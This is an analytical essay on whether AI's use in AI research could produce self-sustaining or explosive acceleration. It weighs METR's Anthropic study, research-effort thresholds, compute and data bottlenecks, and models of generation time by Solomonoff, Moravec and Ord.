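The pace of model improvement is the strongest evidence, because a feedback loop would eventually have to raise it, though it can also rise for other reasons. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index grew almost twice as fast in the most recent two years of its data as in the two years before. The change came in April 2024, when Claude wrote almost none of Anthropic's code.

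Epoch AI notes that the 2024 acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, and with a growing emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from whether its attempts succeed. People developed those methods, so the acceleration is not evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

Estimates of a more recent acceleration depend heavily on when it is assumed to have begun. The online post *Over eight months of progress in two* compares Anthropic's calculations of how fast its models gained ECI points before and after different releases. If the change came with Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, the pace rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year, a factor of 1.86. If it came with Opus 4.6 in February 2026, the pace rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, a factor of 4.28. The second estimate doesn't establish a trend,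 because it relies mainly on one unusually good model, Mythos Preview, which came two months later and scored about eight points higher.

On 5 November 2026 METR published the first outside study of Anthropic's pace of progress to use the company's confidential data. From 12 August to 29 October, its researchers interviewed staff and had access to information on training and compute and the scores of unreleased models. Using Anthropic's own benchmark index, they found that progress since October 2025 had been 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos*, METR warned that the estimate carried considerable uncertainty and that the speedup could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times.

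METR concluded that growth in compute did not explain the acceleration, and attributed about 80% of it to the use of AI in research. That share alone would have made progress about 1.7 times as fast as before. Anthropic's researchers still used Claude mainly as an assistant, so the acceleration did not depend on AI working autonomously.

If AI really did make progress 1.7 times as fast, Anthropic's estimate of how uplift affects progress looks too pessimistic, because it implies that its researchers are about 17 times as productive as they would be without AI. The AI Futures Project's figure implies about 5 times, and Redwood's about 3.4. In informal Slack polls in October, some employees said that the latest model let them work up to 12 times as fast, which is still below 17, and such answers tend to be too high.

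METR's result has several weaknesses of its own:

- Anthropic could redact confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.
- The index measures tasks that are easy to check, on which AI may have improved more than on others.
- Progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent pace look exceptional by comparison.

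ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) includes a reply from Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic. He accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but says the redacted details are commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. He agrees that AI is speeding up research at Anthropic, but says "it's hard to say exactly how much".

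METR's study is good evidence that AI now speeds up AI research at one company, and it is stronger evidence than the company's own surveys. It doesn't show whether the acceleration will sustain itself or fade. Answering that requires estimating how much research the next improvement will add.

### A threshold of 15% per point

Cunningham and colleagues made such an estimate in September 2026. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration multiplies three factors:

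*returns to research effort × research effort gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from efficiency > 1*

The returns to research effort, r, are estimated from past growth rates. Algorithmic efficiency tripled each year, according to a 2024 estimate, while the numbers of researchers and chips each roughly tripled too. Dividing the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of these inputs gives an r of about 1.

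The estimate of how efficiency affects capability comes from comparing models trained with different amounts of compute. Each doubling of training compute adds about 4.5 ECI points. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling efficiency adds the same amount, since it lets a company get twice as much out of the same chips. The formula uses natural logarithms, so 4.5 points per doubling becomes a factor of 6.5.

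There is almost no direct evidence on the remaining factor, the research effort gained per ECI point. With the other two factors at 1 and 6.5, it has to exceed 1/6.5, which means each additional ECI point must raise research effort by more than about 15%.

Gaining one ECI point through better software takes about 15% more efficiency. With r at 1, further improvements then become about 15% harder to find, so keeping up the pace takes about 15% more research effort. Progress accelerates if the new model supplies more than that. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point above Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15% more productive.

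To estimate the real figure roughly, Cunningham and colleagues used the fourfold uplift from Anthropic's survey. They compared Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers any faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, since 1.09 to the 16th power is about 4. To average 15% per point, the uplift would need to be more than ninefold.

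Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It comes from employees' own estimates, and it measures how much more people produce, while people are only one input to research. One study they cite found that researchers' pay made up about a third of the cost of training a model. If staff also account for a third of research effort, making them four times as productive multiplies total effort by only about 1.6. That would be about 3% per point, a fifth of the threshold.

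However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. If the first ten points made research only 1.5 times as productive, because early coding tools helped little, then the last six made it a further 2.7 times as productive. That is about 18% per point, which is above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect is probably increasing, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Chan and colleagues draw on this calculation when they write that gains from newer systems are probably approaching the threshold.

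The METR study appeared after this calculation but does not overturn it. More productive research can double the pace of progress even when each ECI point adds less than 15%, but in that case the acceleration would fade unless the company kept adding people or chips.

### Data that would change the answer

The 15% threshold depends on an estimate of efficiency growth from 2024. Cunningham and colleagues list several other estimates, and the table shows how the threshold would change under each if research effort still tripled every year.

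| Growth in algorithmic efficiency per year | r | Research effort needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.00 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.14 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.10 | 7% |

The highest estimate, from 2026, covers every stage of training. If it is right, the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% that Cunningham and colleagues calculated. Whether the loop is still short of sustaining itself would then depend on how much employees had overstated their fourfold gain. Outsiders cannot easily tell which estimate is right, because companies have published little about the compute they used to train models since 2024.

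Research effort may also have grown faster than the threefold a year used in the calculation. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues left out spending on running these models because it was probably still small compared with spending on staff and experiments. If total research effort grew fivefold a year, r would be about 0.7 and the threshold about 23%.

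Another method does not rely on employees' estimates. Earlier research on the trade-off between better models and more computing implies that one more ECI point is worth roughly 15% to 30% more AI researchers. Multiplying this by the share of research spending that goes on running AI researchers gives the research effort gained per point. Even at 30%, a company would have to spend more than half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 15% the entire budget would not quite be enough. This suggests that the present loop is weak, but the 15% to 30% range comes from combining two older studies that used different tasks and models, and no company has published its spending share.

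The calculation also leaves out money. Better models attract customers and investors, who pay for more chips, which help to produce better models. Cunningham and colleagues include this loop in a fuller model but not in the calibration, partly because they expect it to be slower. The loop could sustain an acceleration even where software improvements alone could not.

In a note for METR, Whitfill and Cunningham describe the calibration as "very loose and meant to be a first draft". They are most uncertain about how much a more capable model speeds up the discovery of better algorithms. A company could measure this directly with a randomised trial, giving some research teams a new model, leaving others with the old one, and comparing how much each group achieved. The trial would have to measure finished research rather than lines of code. Companies could also publish how they divide research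 spending between staff, experiments and running AI, and what share of technical advances AI produced. Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a cheaper method, in which companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

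## Tasks, experiments and data that could hold progress back

Every estimate of r so far comes from years in which laboratories added researchers, chips and data at the same time. If AI multiplied only the research labour, a laboratory might run short of chips or data, and people would still have to do any task that AI could not. The feedback loop could then stall even if returns to research effort were strong.

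### Tasks that AI cannot do

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and AI learns to do 90 days' worth of the work 20 times as fast. That part now takes 4.5 days. The other 10 days' worth still needs people, so the project takes 14.5 days and the laboratory works 6.9 times as fast. The rule behind this is Amdahl's law, named after the computer engineer Gene Amdahl:

*overall speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of work not accelerated + share accelerated ÷ its speed-up)*

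Even with infinitely fast AI, the project would take 10 days, so the laboratory could never work more than ten times as fast. The gains from faster AI also shrink well before that limit. Doubling the AI's speed from 20 to 40 times a person's makes the whole project only 18% faster, so each round of improvement contributes less to the next.

*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2017) applies similar reasoning to a whole economy. In its model, production needs many different tasks, some done by machines and the rest by people. Doing more of one task cannot make up for a lack of another, so the "weak links" limit total output. As automated goods become cheap, people spend a smaller share of their income on them, as has happened with food, and the slow-growing parts make up more of the economy. Economists call this pattern Baumol's cost disease, after William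 Baumol, who described it in 1967. Growth then depends on whatever is "essential and yet hard to improve". Aghion and colleagues argue that the same limits can prevent explosive growth when AI automates the production of ideas.

Computers are an example of a strong link among weaker ones. Jones points out in *AI and Our Economic Future* that people now have 100 million times as many transistors on their desks as they did in the 1970s, but are not 100 million times as productive. He expects weak links to slow any acceleration that AI brings to the economy, though he thinks an acceleration is distinctly possible.

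Amdahl's limit of ten assumes that the list of human tasks stays the same. If AI took over half of the remaining human work each year, the human part of the project would shrink from 10 days to 5 and then to 2.5, and the limit would rise from 10 to 20 and then to 40. Aghion and colleagues show that automating a constant fraction of the remaining tasks in each period can produce steady exponential growth, even with a fixed workforce and some tasks always left to do. People whose tasks have been automated can concentrate on the few that remain. For growth to accelerate, AI would have to take over the remaining tasks at an increasing rate, or take over all of them.

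A model by Tom Davidson and three economists, which Chan and colleagues cite, supports this. In the model, fast enough automation of both software and hardware research could in principle cause an explosion even if some tasks are not automated. Nobody knows which tasks those would be. One candidate is research "taste", the ability to judge which ideas are worth pursuing, although Chan and colleagues report that in some situations AI systems can already predict better than experts which research ideas will work.

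If human tasks were the bottleneck, they would take up a growing share of each project. In the example above, their share grows from 10% of the schedule to 69%. Laboratories would compete harder for the few people who could do that work, and a better model would hardly shorten projects. Anthropic's agents wait a long time for human input, which is consistent with such a bottleneck, but this is weak evidence because a company can leave a cheap agent idle without delaying anything important.

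### Can more researchers make up for fewer experiments?

Two inputs are *substitutes* if more of one can make up for less of the other, as with trains and buses. They are *complements* if each is of little use without the other, as with left and right shoes. Researchers may be able to replace some computing power by planning experiments more carefully, dropping weak ideas before testing them and trying the rest on small models. But if every promising idea eventually needs a large test, adding a million researchers will mostly make the wait for chips longer.

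The *elasticity of substitution*, σ (sigma), measures how much an employer changes the mix of two inputs when their relative price changes. Suppose researchers' pay doubles while the price of compute stays the same. A laboratory then keeps the same amount of compute per researcher if σ is 0, doubles it if σ is 1, and raises it sixfold if σ is 2.58. The inputs are substitutes when σ is above 1 and complements when it is below 1.

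When σ is below 1 and the supply of chips is fixed, adding researchers can speed up the work only up to a limit. Tom Davidson's *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* calculates that for mild complements, with σ at about 0.83, even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI would make software progress only about 30 times as fast. The other rows of the table use the same formula, with equal weight on researchers and compute and no duplicated work.

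| σ | Greatest possible speed-up with fixed compute |
|---|---|
| 0 | none |
| 0.5 | 2 times |
| 0.83 | about 30 times |
| 0.9 | about 500 times |
| 1 or more | no limit |

A 30-fold limit on the speed-up would rule out growth to infinity, but it would still allow a year's progress in 12 days. To rule out an intelligence explosion in the ordinary sense of years of progress within months, someone would therefore have to show that compute and researchers are strong complements, not just that they are complements.

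### Opposite results from the same companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) gives the first estimate of σ for leading AI companies. It uses 27 annual observations on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, covering each company's headcount, wages and compute, and the rental price of the chips it was probably using. The paper looks at how compute per employee changed as staff became more expensive relative to compute.

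The first model counts all research compute equally. The second counts how many experiments a company could run at close to the size of the largest AI models it trains. The two models gave opposite results.

| Data used | σ when counting compute | σ when counting near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
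| All, with compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

An elasticity of substitution cannot be negative, but the negative estimates are not clearly different from zero. In the second model, researchers and experiments are therefore close to perfect complements, and adding researchers without adding experiments achieves nothing. Whitfill and Wu describe the results as similar in all their checks, but the 0.89 in the last row is just below the dividing line of 1. The limit would still be in the hundreds under the formula in the previous table, so this makes little practical difference.

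The models give different results because the price of compute fell while the size of frontier models grew. If a unit of compute becomes ten times cheaper but a frontier model needs 100 times as much of it, a frontier-sized experiment becomes ten times more expensive. In both models, the companies spent a growing share of their money on compute and a shrinking share on staff. If the relevant input is compute, they spent more on it as it became cheaper, which is how buyers treat substitutes. If the relevant input is frontier experiments, they spent more on these even as they became more expensive, because they could not do without them.

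In the first model, progress accelerates if r exceeds 1. In the second, adding AI researchers cannot speed up the work for long, so progress would accelerate only if ideas became easier to find as the technology advanced. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a fixed team of people could then have produced an explosion on its own.

The first model rests on somewhat better data. But if it were correct, accounting for the size of frontier models should not have changed the estimate of σ, and the estimate changed completely. That is a reason to take the second model seriously, but it also has a major weakness. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, based on a press report about OpenAI in 2024. This meant assuming that the number of frontier-sized experiments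 a company could run never changed, and that number is one of the two inputs the second model compares.

Even the figure for that one year is uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used 10% of its 2024 research and development compute for final training runs and 90% for experiments. The two sources may define training differently. The ratio would not matter if it had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

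*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) also works out the intermediate case, where σ is exactly 1. Adding researchers then always helps, but only in proportion to their share of research spending. OpenAI spent $700 million on salaries and $1 billion on research compute in 2024, so compute made up 59% of the total. After adjusting for equity pay and for staff who do no research, Ho and Whitfill put compute's share at up to 75%, and they settle on about two-thirds. That leaves a third for researchers, so the effective r is a third of the usual estimate. Their central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 fall to between 0.4 and 0.6, and at those values progress fades.

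This reduction assumes that better software adds AI researchers but not experiments. Forethought points out that better algorithms have also made experiments and training runs more efficient. If each doubling of efficiency gave a laboratory twice as many useful experiments as well as twice as many AI researchers, the reduction would disappear. Whitfill and Wu's second model excludes this gain because the same improvement also makes the frontier model more powerful, and experiments have to grow with it. Both the intermediate case and the choice between the two models therefore depend on whether an experiment must grow with the frontier model to remain useful.

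### The case for small experiments

Researchers can already predict some large-scale results from very small experiments by training a series of small models, plotting how performance improves with compute, and extending the curve. Chan and colleagues think that more research could improve these predictions, and that laboratories could also turn to methods that need less compute or to improvements that need no experiments.

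If a test at a thousandth of the frontier scale were reliable, a laboratory could try a thousand ideas with the compute that one full-sized test requires. But Whitfill and Wu show that a fixed reduction in the compute per test does not change the condition for an explosion. It multiplies the number of experiments once, and after that the laboratory is again limited by how many it can run. For progress to keep accelerating, AI researchers would have to keep getting better at learning from small tests, so that a ten-thousandth of the scale was enough, and then even less.

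Some improvements hardly show up in small tests. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study that found algorithmic efficiency improving 2.5-fold a year for frontier-sized models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. A researcher with only small models would have missed much of that progress or rejected ideas that work well at scale. Success in small tests may also fail to carry over fully. Anthropic's Claude agents developed a successful method for supervising a stronger model, but it did not transfer cleanly to larger models.

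The same finding raises a second difficulty, which is using ideas rather than discovering them. In an extreme case that Cunningham and colleagues describe, better algorithms help only as long as there is enough training compute to use them. In that case, if the supply of chips stopped growing, capabilities would eventually stop improving, however many good ideas the AI researchers had. But the past may be misleading. Developers may have found methods that suit large models because they were building larger models every year, and a laboratory with a fixed supply of chips might look for other methods and find them.

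### Experiments that could settle the question

Ho and Whitfill think that researchers have learned most of what they can from existing data, and they propose experiments instead. One would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measure how many useful innovations each researcher produced. If those with small budgets produced nearly as many as those with large ones, compute would be a weak bottleneck. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones.

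The second experiment is hard to run because testing an idea at frontier scale takes as much compute as training a frontier model, and only a few companies have that much. Ho and Whitfill also suggest a cheaper approach: checking whether past advances came mostly from laboratories with a lot of compute or from the same researchers repeatedly. Cunningham and colleagues would vary labour as well as compute, perhaps using AI agents instead of people to save money. Their proposed survey of research managers could also help. If managers expected little from doubling either researchers or compute alone, but a great deal from doubling both, that would suggest the two are strong complements.

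Without running an experiment, an observer could look for signs that compute is a strict bottleneck. A laboratory with this bottleneck could add many AI researchers without progressing any faster, then speed up when new chips arrived. Its experiments would wait longer for a place on the cluster, and its staff would argue about compute more than about hiring. OpenAI's report of a 100-fold rise in the share of research compute used to run coding models is slight evidence against a strict bottleneck, because a company desperately short of compute for experiments would have had little reason to give chips to more AI programmers. But the share probably started very small, so the company may have given up few experiments.

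### Data that AI can make and data that it cannot

Language models have learned mostly from internet text and from examples written by experts. Chan and colleagues expect that after 2028 the internet will not provide enough new data to maintain even today's pace. People may also struggle to write useful examples for an AI that is better at the task than they are.

In mathematics and programming, developers overcome this with reinforcement learning, because a program can check which of the model's attempts succeed. A laboratory can produce checked attempts as fast as its computers can run. Much of AI research suits this method, since an agent can change training code, run it and soon see whether it works better.

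In biology, a model can propose a drug in seconds, but finding out whether the drug is safe requires tests on cells, animals and eventually patients. Chan and colleagues expect progress in such fields to rely more on slower, costlier and less reliable feedback. A thousand times as many AI biologists could propose more drugs, but they could not complete a two-year trial in a day.

How much a data shortage would slow AI's development of its successors depends on how much past progress came from data. Cunningham and colleagues cite Beren Millidge, who in 2025 attributed most algorithmic progress to better data. They also cite a 2024 study that argued, by contrast, that most progress lets developers get more out of the same data. If the study is right, a shortage would matter less. Ho and Whitfill would consider a software explosion less likely if most progress turned out to come from data quality.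 They add that AI can also improve data by filtering it, checking it and generating more varied problems.

Cunningham and colleagues think that removing poor text from the initial training data probably gives a one-time boost. Data for later stages of training may be easier to expand, especially if AI can design the tasks the next model practises on.

In a data shortage, unlike a compute shortage, larger training runs would bring smaller gains than expected from past trends, and new chips would not help much. Companies would pay more to experts and data suppliers, and compete for customers whose work generated useful records. AI systems would keep improving at tasks that a program can check, while their performance on other tasks fell behind. Only the last of these signs is easy to see from outside, because companies publish almost nothing about what they spend on data.

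### Faster progress in AI research than in other work

The feedback loop only requires AI to become better at AI research. Cunningham and colleagues therefore distinguish *narrow* capabilities, which help find better algorithms, from *broad* ones, which are useful in the rest of the economy. Narrow capabilities could accelerate even if broad ones do not.

Suppose that successive doublings of algorithmic efficiency take six, five and four months. Suppose also that these doublings add 10, 7 and 4 points to a score for medical work, because the models lack data from hospitals. The score then rises by 1.7 points a month, then 1.4, then 1.0, so progress in medicine slows down even though AI research is speeding up.

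A narrow acceleration could still have large effects. Cunningham and colleagues think it is more likely in the near term than a broad one, and they expect it to include many tasks that are easy to check, such as software development and parts of mathematics. It could become broad if an AI system working only to raise benchmark scores discovered how to learn from very few examples, or how to keep learning after its release, since either ability would help with work for which data are scarce. But AI might be good at small measurable improvements and poor at such breakthroughs, in which case the acceleration would remain narrow.

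If broad capabilities were falling behind, scores on checkable tasks would improve faster than results in ordinary work. Some evidence of such a gap already exists. In a 2026 survey of more than 5,000 executives, cited by Cunningham and colleagues, nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by only 1.4% over the next three. But this could reflect how slowly firms adopt new technology rather than a lack of ability in AI.

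### Growth spurts

Even within AI research, AI may help with some tasks far more than others, which would produce the growth spurts that Cunningham and colleagues describe. Suppose that training a model involves two processes, each using 50 units of compute, and that in every round AI halves the compute needed for the second but cannot improve the first. The total falls from 100 units to 75 and then to 62.5, but the spurt fades because each round reduces the total by less and it can never fall below 50.

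| Round | First process | Second process | Total compute | Gain in overall efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50 | 50 | 100 | – |
| 1 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 33% |
| 2 | 50 | 12.5 | 62.5 | 20% |
| 3 | 50 | 6.3 | 56.3 | 11% |
| 4 | 50 | 3.1 | 53.1 | 6% |

The AI is as successful in the fourth round as in the first, but the laboratory gains far less from that success. Amdahl's law also applies here, to the compute a model needs rather than the time a project takes. Progress could speed up again if AI learned to improve the first process.

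A spurt can also end when a process reaches a natural limit. If the code that runs calculations on a chip already uses 50% of the chip's capacity, no programmer, human or artificial, can make it more than twice as fast. Other algorithms have improved by several orders of magnitude and may still improve a lot.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most with work whose results take few resources to check, such as making a finished model run faster, and least with work whose results take many, such as creating new designs for the model itself. Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, an AI agent that searches for better algorithms, has produced a modest early gain. According to Whitfill and Wu, its discoveries cut the time needed to train a language model by 1%.

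A company could detect a spurt by recording which parts of the training process AI had improved and how much compute each part still used. If nearly all the gains came from a few parts whose share of total compute was shrinking, the acceleration would soon end. An outsider who saw only the overall rate of progress could mistake the first two rounds in the table for a self-sustaining loop.

### Lambert's account of progress in the laboratories

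The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert argued in 2025 that several of these bottlenecks already shaped AI research. His essay *State of play of AI progress*, published in Interconnects, responded to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI first doubles the speed of AI research and eventually makes it 100 times as fast.

Lambert thought that people misread the steep rise in benchmark scores. Laboratories treat a new benchmark as a training goal and may pay up to millions of dollars for new data that look almost identical to the test, though they do not train on the test itself. Scores on a hard test can then rise from nearly zero to over 20% soon after its release. On this account, the rise reflects what researchers chose to work on, and the model may not have improved as much at everything else.

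Lambert also thought that research on data was too messy to automate quickly. Researchers look through examples, develop intuitions and start large training runs on little more than a hunch. While working on a model called Tülu 3, his team found that a small set of artificial examples of following instructions also improved the model's mathematics and reasoning. He called this a lucky find that no agent would have reached by steadily raising a score. He had similar doubts about reinforcement learning. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, trained in a world consisting only of Go, whereas AI research and most other work have no such clear boundaries. He expected AI to make research easier and faster, but without "an obvious acceleration".

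Part of this is now out of date. Lambert discussed why AI had made no discoveries despite having read so much, a common question at the time. In May 2026, a model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture, and no laboratory could have bought training data containing the answer. METR's estimate that progress at Anthropic became 1.9 times as fast also counts against his forecast, although it is uncertain and far below 100 times. His description of research itself has held up better, since people still supervise AI's work and GPT-6 still fails some debugging tasks.

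In a comment on Lambert's essay, a reader who thinks a software explosion is likely replied that *AI 2027* already allows for much of what Lambert described. In the scenario, AI that can do all the coding makes research only about five times as fast, and the reader expected closer to three. The speed-up reaches 25 times only when AI surpasses people at all of AI research, including the messy work with data. Without help from AI, people would need about five years to get from the first stage to the second. Lambert's argument is therefore strongest against the idea that excellent coding alone would be enough. To counter the scenario itself, he would have to show that the messy work will take much longer to automate than *AI 2027* assumes.

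Lambert also proposed watching how companies divide their compute between research and inference. If a little more research compute brought much faster progress, companies would prioritize research over serving customers, so a falling share for research and a rising share for inference would suggest that he was right. This split has since become harder to interpret, because a company that runs thousands of AI agents to write and test its next model is using inference compute for research. An observer would have to separate that use from answering customers' questions, and Cunningham and colleagues found no published data on how much companies spend on inference for research.

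## How long each round of improvement takes

An AI system that discovers a better way to train models gains nothing from it until a laboratory has trained a new model that way. In the meantime the laboratory has only the AI researchers it already had, however good the discovery was. The speed of a feedback loop therefore depends on the generation time, the time needed to go once round the loop, as much as on the gain from each round:

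*doubling time = generation time ÷ number of doublings per round*

A loop that doubles efficiency every three months is as fast as one that quadruples it every six.

### From aircraft to software

Boeing launched its 787 airliner in April 2004, and regulators certified it in August 2011. If each round takes more than seven years, an engineer could apply the lessons of one finished aircraft to the next about five times in a career. For chips, each doubling under Moore's Law took about two years. Training a leading AI model takes about three months or more. The table shows how much each round would have to improve a technology to make it a thousand times better in ten years.

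| Technology | Time per round | Complete rounds in ten years | Gain needed per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Airliner, launch to certification | about 7 years | 1 | 1,000-fold |
| Chips, at the pace of Moore's Law | about 2 years | 5 | 4-fold |
| New AI model, training run only | 3 months | 40 | 19% |
| Improvement to a finished model | 1 week | 520 | 1.3% |

The week in the last row is only an illustration, because the time such improvements take varies widely. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, the philosopher Toby Ord gives times ranging from decades, for a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips, to seconds, for a better "scaffold" (the software that gives a model its instructions and tools). Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly, because they change only a small part of the system. For example, an agent that keeps rewriting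 its own scaffold doesn't change the underlying model.

Three months covers only the training run, and the research before it also takes time. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (Forethought, March 2025) put the gap between new frontier models at one to two years. Companies now release models more often. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Opus 4.6 in February 2026 and Mythos Preview in April. But release dates don't show how often a company trains a model from scratch, because a new release may be an improved version of an existing model.

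### Infinitely many doublings in four years

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff (1985) worked out what would happen if each round of improvement made the next one shorter. At the time, the computing power that a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years. He reasoned that it would double every two years once there were as many artificial computer scientists as human ones. The same money would then buy more artificial scientists, who would make computers cheaper still.

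In Solomonoff's equations, the number of scientists reaches infinity on a date that depends on spending. This takes four to five years if one year's budget, at the starting price, buys as much capacity as all human computer scientists have. With a tenth of that budget it takes about 11 years, and with a hundredth more than 21. Solomonoff did not expect this to happen literally. He wrote that "infinity is a bit high" and predicted at least a 100-fold increase over the 11 years. He thought the weakest assumption was that computers would keep getting cheaper exponentially. They had done so only because engineers kept finding new technologies, from vacuum tubes to integrated circuits.

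Ord retells the example in a simpler form. Suppose AI does all the research, and doubling the speed of computers doubles the speed at which the AI works. If the first doubling takes two years, the second takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

*2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years*

In a simple model, infinitely many doublings fit into four years. The model leaves out the rising difficulty of chip research, physical limits and the time needed to manufacture each new chip.

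*Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999), by the roboticist Hans Moravec, models a continuous version in which each addition to the world's knowledge multiplies the speed of computers. When people do the research, knowledge grows steadily and computers follow Moore's Law. When computers do it, knowledge grows in proportion to their speed, and both knowledge and speed reach infinity in the time that people would have needed to make computers 2.7 times as fast. If people double the speed every two years, that takes 2.9 years, compared with four in Ord's version. The continuous model is faster only because the AI benefits from every small gain immediately, whereas in Ord's version it has to wait until each doubling is complete.

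Now suppose no round can take less than three months, about the length of a current training run. The first four doublings still take 24, 12, 6 and 3 months, but every later one takes 3 months.

| Time since the start | Every round takes two years | Rounds keep halving | Rounds halve to a minimum of three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2 times as fast | 2 times | 2 times |
| 3.75 years | 2 times | 16 times | 16 times |
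| 4 years | 4 times | infinite | 32 times |
| 5 years | 4 times | – | 512 times |
| 10 years | 32 times | – | about 540 million times |

After 3.75 years, growth settles at four doublings a year, or 16-fold. With a minimum of one month, it would settle at 12 doublings a year, or about 4,100-fold. Both rates are extremely fast, but any minimum, however short, prevents growth from becoming infinite.

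### The condition for infinite growth

Ord's paper, published in August 2026, proves a general version of this result. Let *Tₙ* be the length of the *n*th round and *ΔAₙ* the amount by which that round raises capability, *A*. Capability reaches infinity in finite time if and only if both of these conditions hold:

- *T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite.* The rounds get shorter so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a limited time.
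- *ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.* Capability eventually passes every level, however high.

If the lengths of the rounds add up to infinity, only a finite number of rounds can finish by any given date. Each round adds a finite amount of capability, so capability is still finite on that date. If the lengths add up to a finite time and capability grows without limit over the rounds, it passes every level within that time.

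Rounds that shrink towards zero can still take an infinite amount of time in total. Suppose the first takes a year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year, and so on. A hundred rounds take about 5.2 years, a million take about 14.4, and the total keeps growing without limit. Capability then never reaches infinity, even if every round multiplies it by far more than the last. If the second round instead takes a quarter of a year, the third a ninth, and so on, all the rounds finish within 1.65 years, and capability reaches infinity even if each round adds only one point. According to Ord, Moravec had already noticed this boundary. If the pattern continues, computers improve quickly enough when the tenth generation is 100 times as fast as the first, but not when it is only 10 times as fast.

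### What this corrects

The growth equation used earlier for AI research assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. This causes little error when rounds are short. Ord gives the example of a microphone 30 metres from the loudspeaker it feeds. The sound gets louder about every tenth of a second, in steps that a listener barely notices. The steps matter in AI development because each round lasts for months.

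In the continuous equation, progress reaches infinity whenever r, the returns to research effort, stays above 1. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, showed that even a small margin above 1 can be enough. Progress reaches infinity after one unit of time if its speed rises with the square of capability, and after 100 units if its speed rises with capability to the power 1.01. When improvement happens in rounds, even a large r is not enough by itself, because the length of the rounds must also shrink towards zero. Ord considers it highly unlikely that anyone could make them arbitrarily short.

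Growth can be faster than exponential even if rounds don't get shorter. Suppose every round takes three months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4, 16, 256 and so on, each factor being the square of the one before. Capability is 32,768 times as high after one year and more than 10^76 times as high after two, but it is finite on every date. Growth that is faster than exponential but always finite is impossible in the continuous equation, and occurs only in a narrow range of cases even in Ord's more general equations. With rounds of fixed length, it happens whenever the percentage gain per round keeps rising without limit.

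Accelerating growth does not show that capability will become infinite. If capability grew by about 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after, and this pattern continued, it would be about 310 times as high after a year but would never become infinite. The distinction may matter little for society. Ord points out that AI progress at a constant ten times its old pace would bring a decade of advances every year, with many of the same dangers.

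Generation time matters more for projections of how fast AI could improve. Chan and colleagues calculated that progress could become ten times as fast within about 1.5 years of full automation. Training efficiency would then double every two weeks. If training still took three months, each new model would have to be trained about 100 times as efficiently as the one before, using only discoveries made by its predecessors. So either training would have to become much shorter, or most improvements would have to reach the AI systems doing the research in some other way.

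### What could shorten training

Using data on 38 leading language models, Epoch AI found in 2025 that training time had grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Longer runs let a company train a larger model on the same chips, but a run that starts later can use better chips and methods. Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues calculated in *The longest training run* (2022) that runs of more than 14 or 15 months would be outperformed by runs that started later. Epoch AI has since estimated the limit at about nine months.

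The same reasoning implies that faster progress would shorten training runs. In the simplest calculation, the longest worthwhile run is one year divided by the combined growth rate of hardware and software. Epoch AI assumes that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that the computing power a dollar buys grows 1.35-fold. The natural logarithms of these two factors add up to 1.4, which gives a limit of 8.6 months, the same as Epoch AI's central estimate. If algorithmic efficiency improved ten times as fast, the limit would fall to about one month. Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in their report for Forethought, also treat the length of a run as a choice. When methods improve every week, a model that takes three months to train is out of date by the time it is finished, so a company has good reason to end the run earlier.

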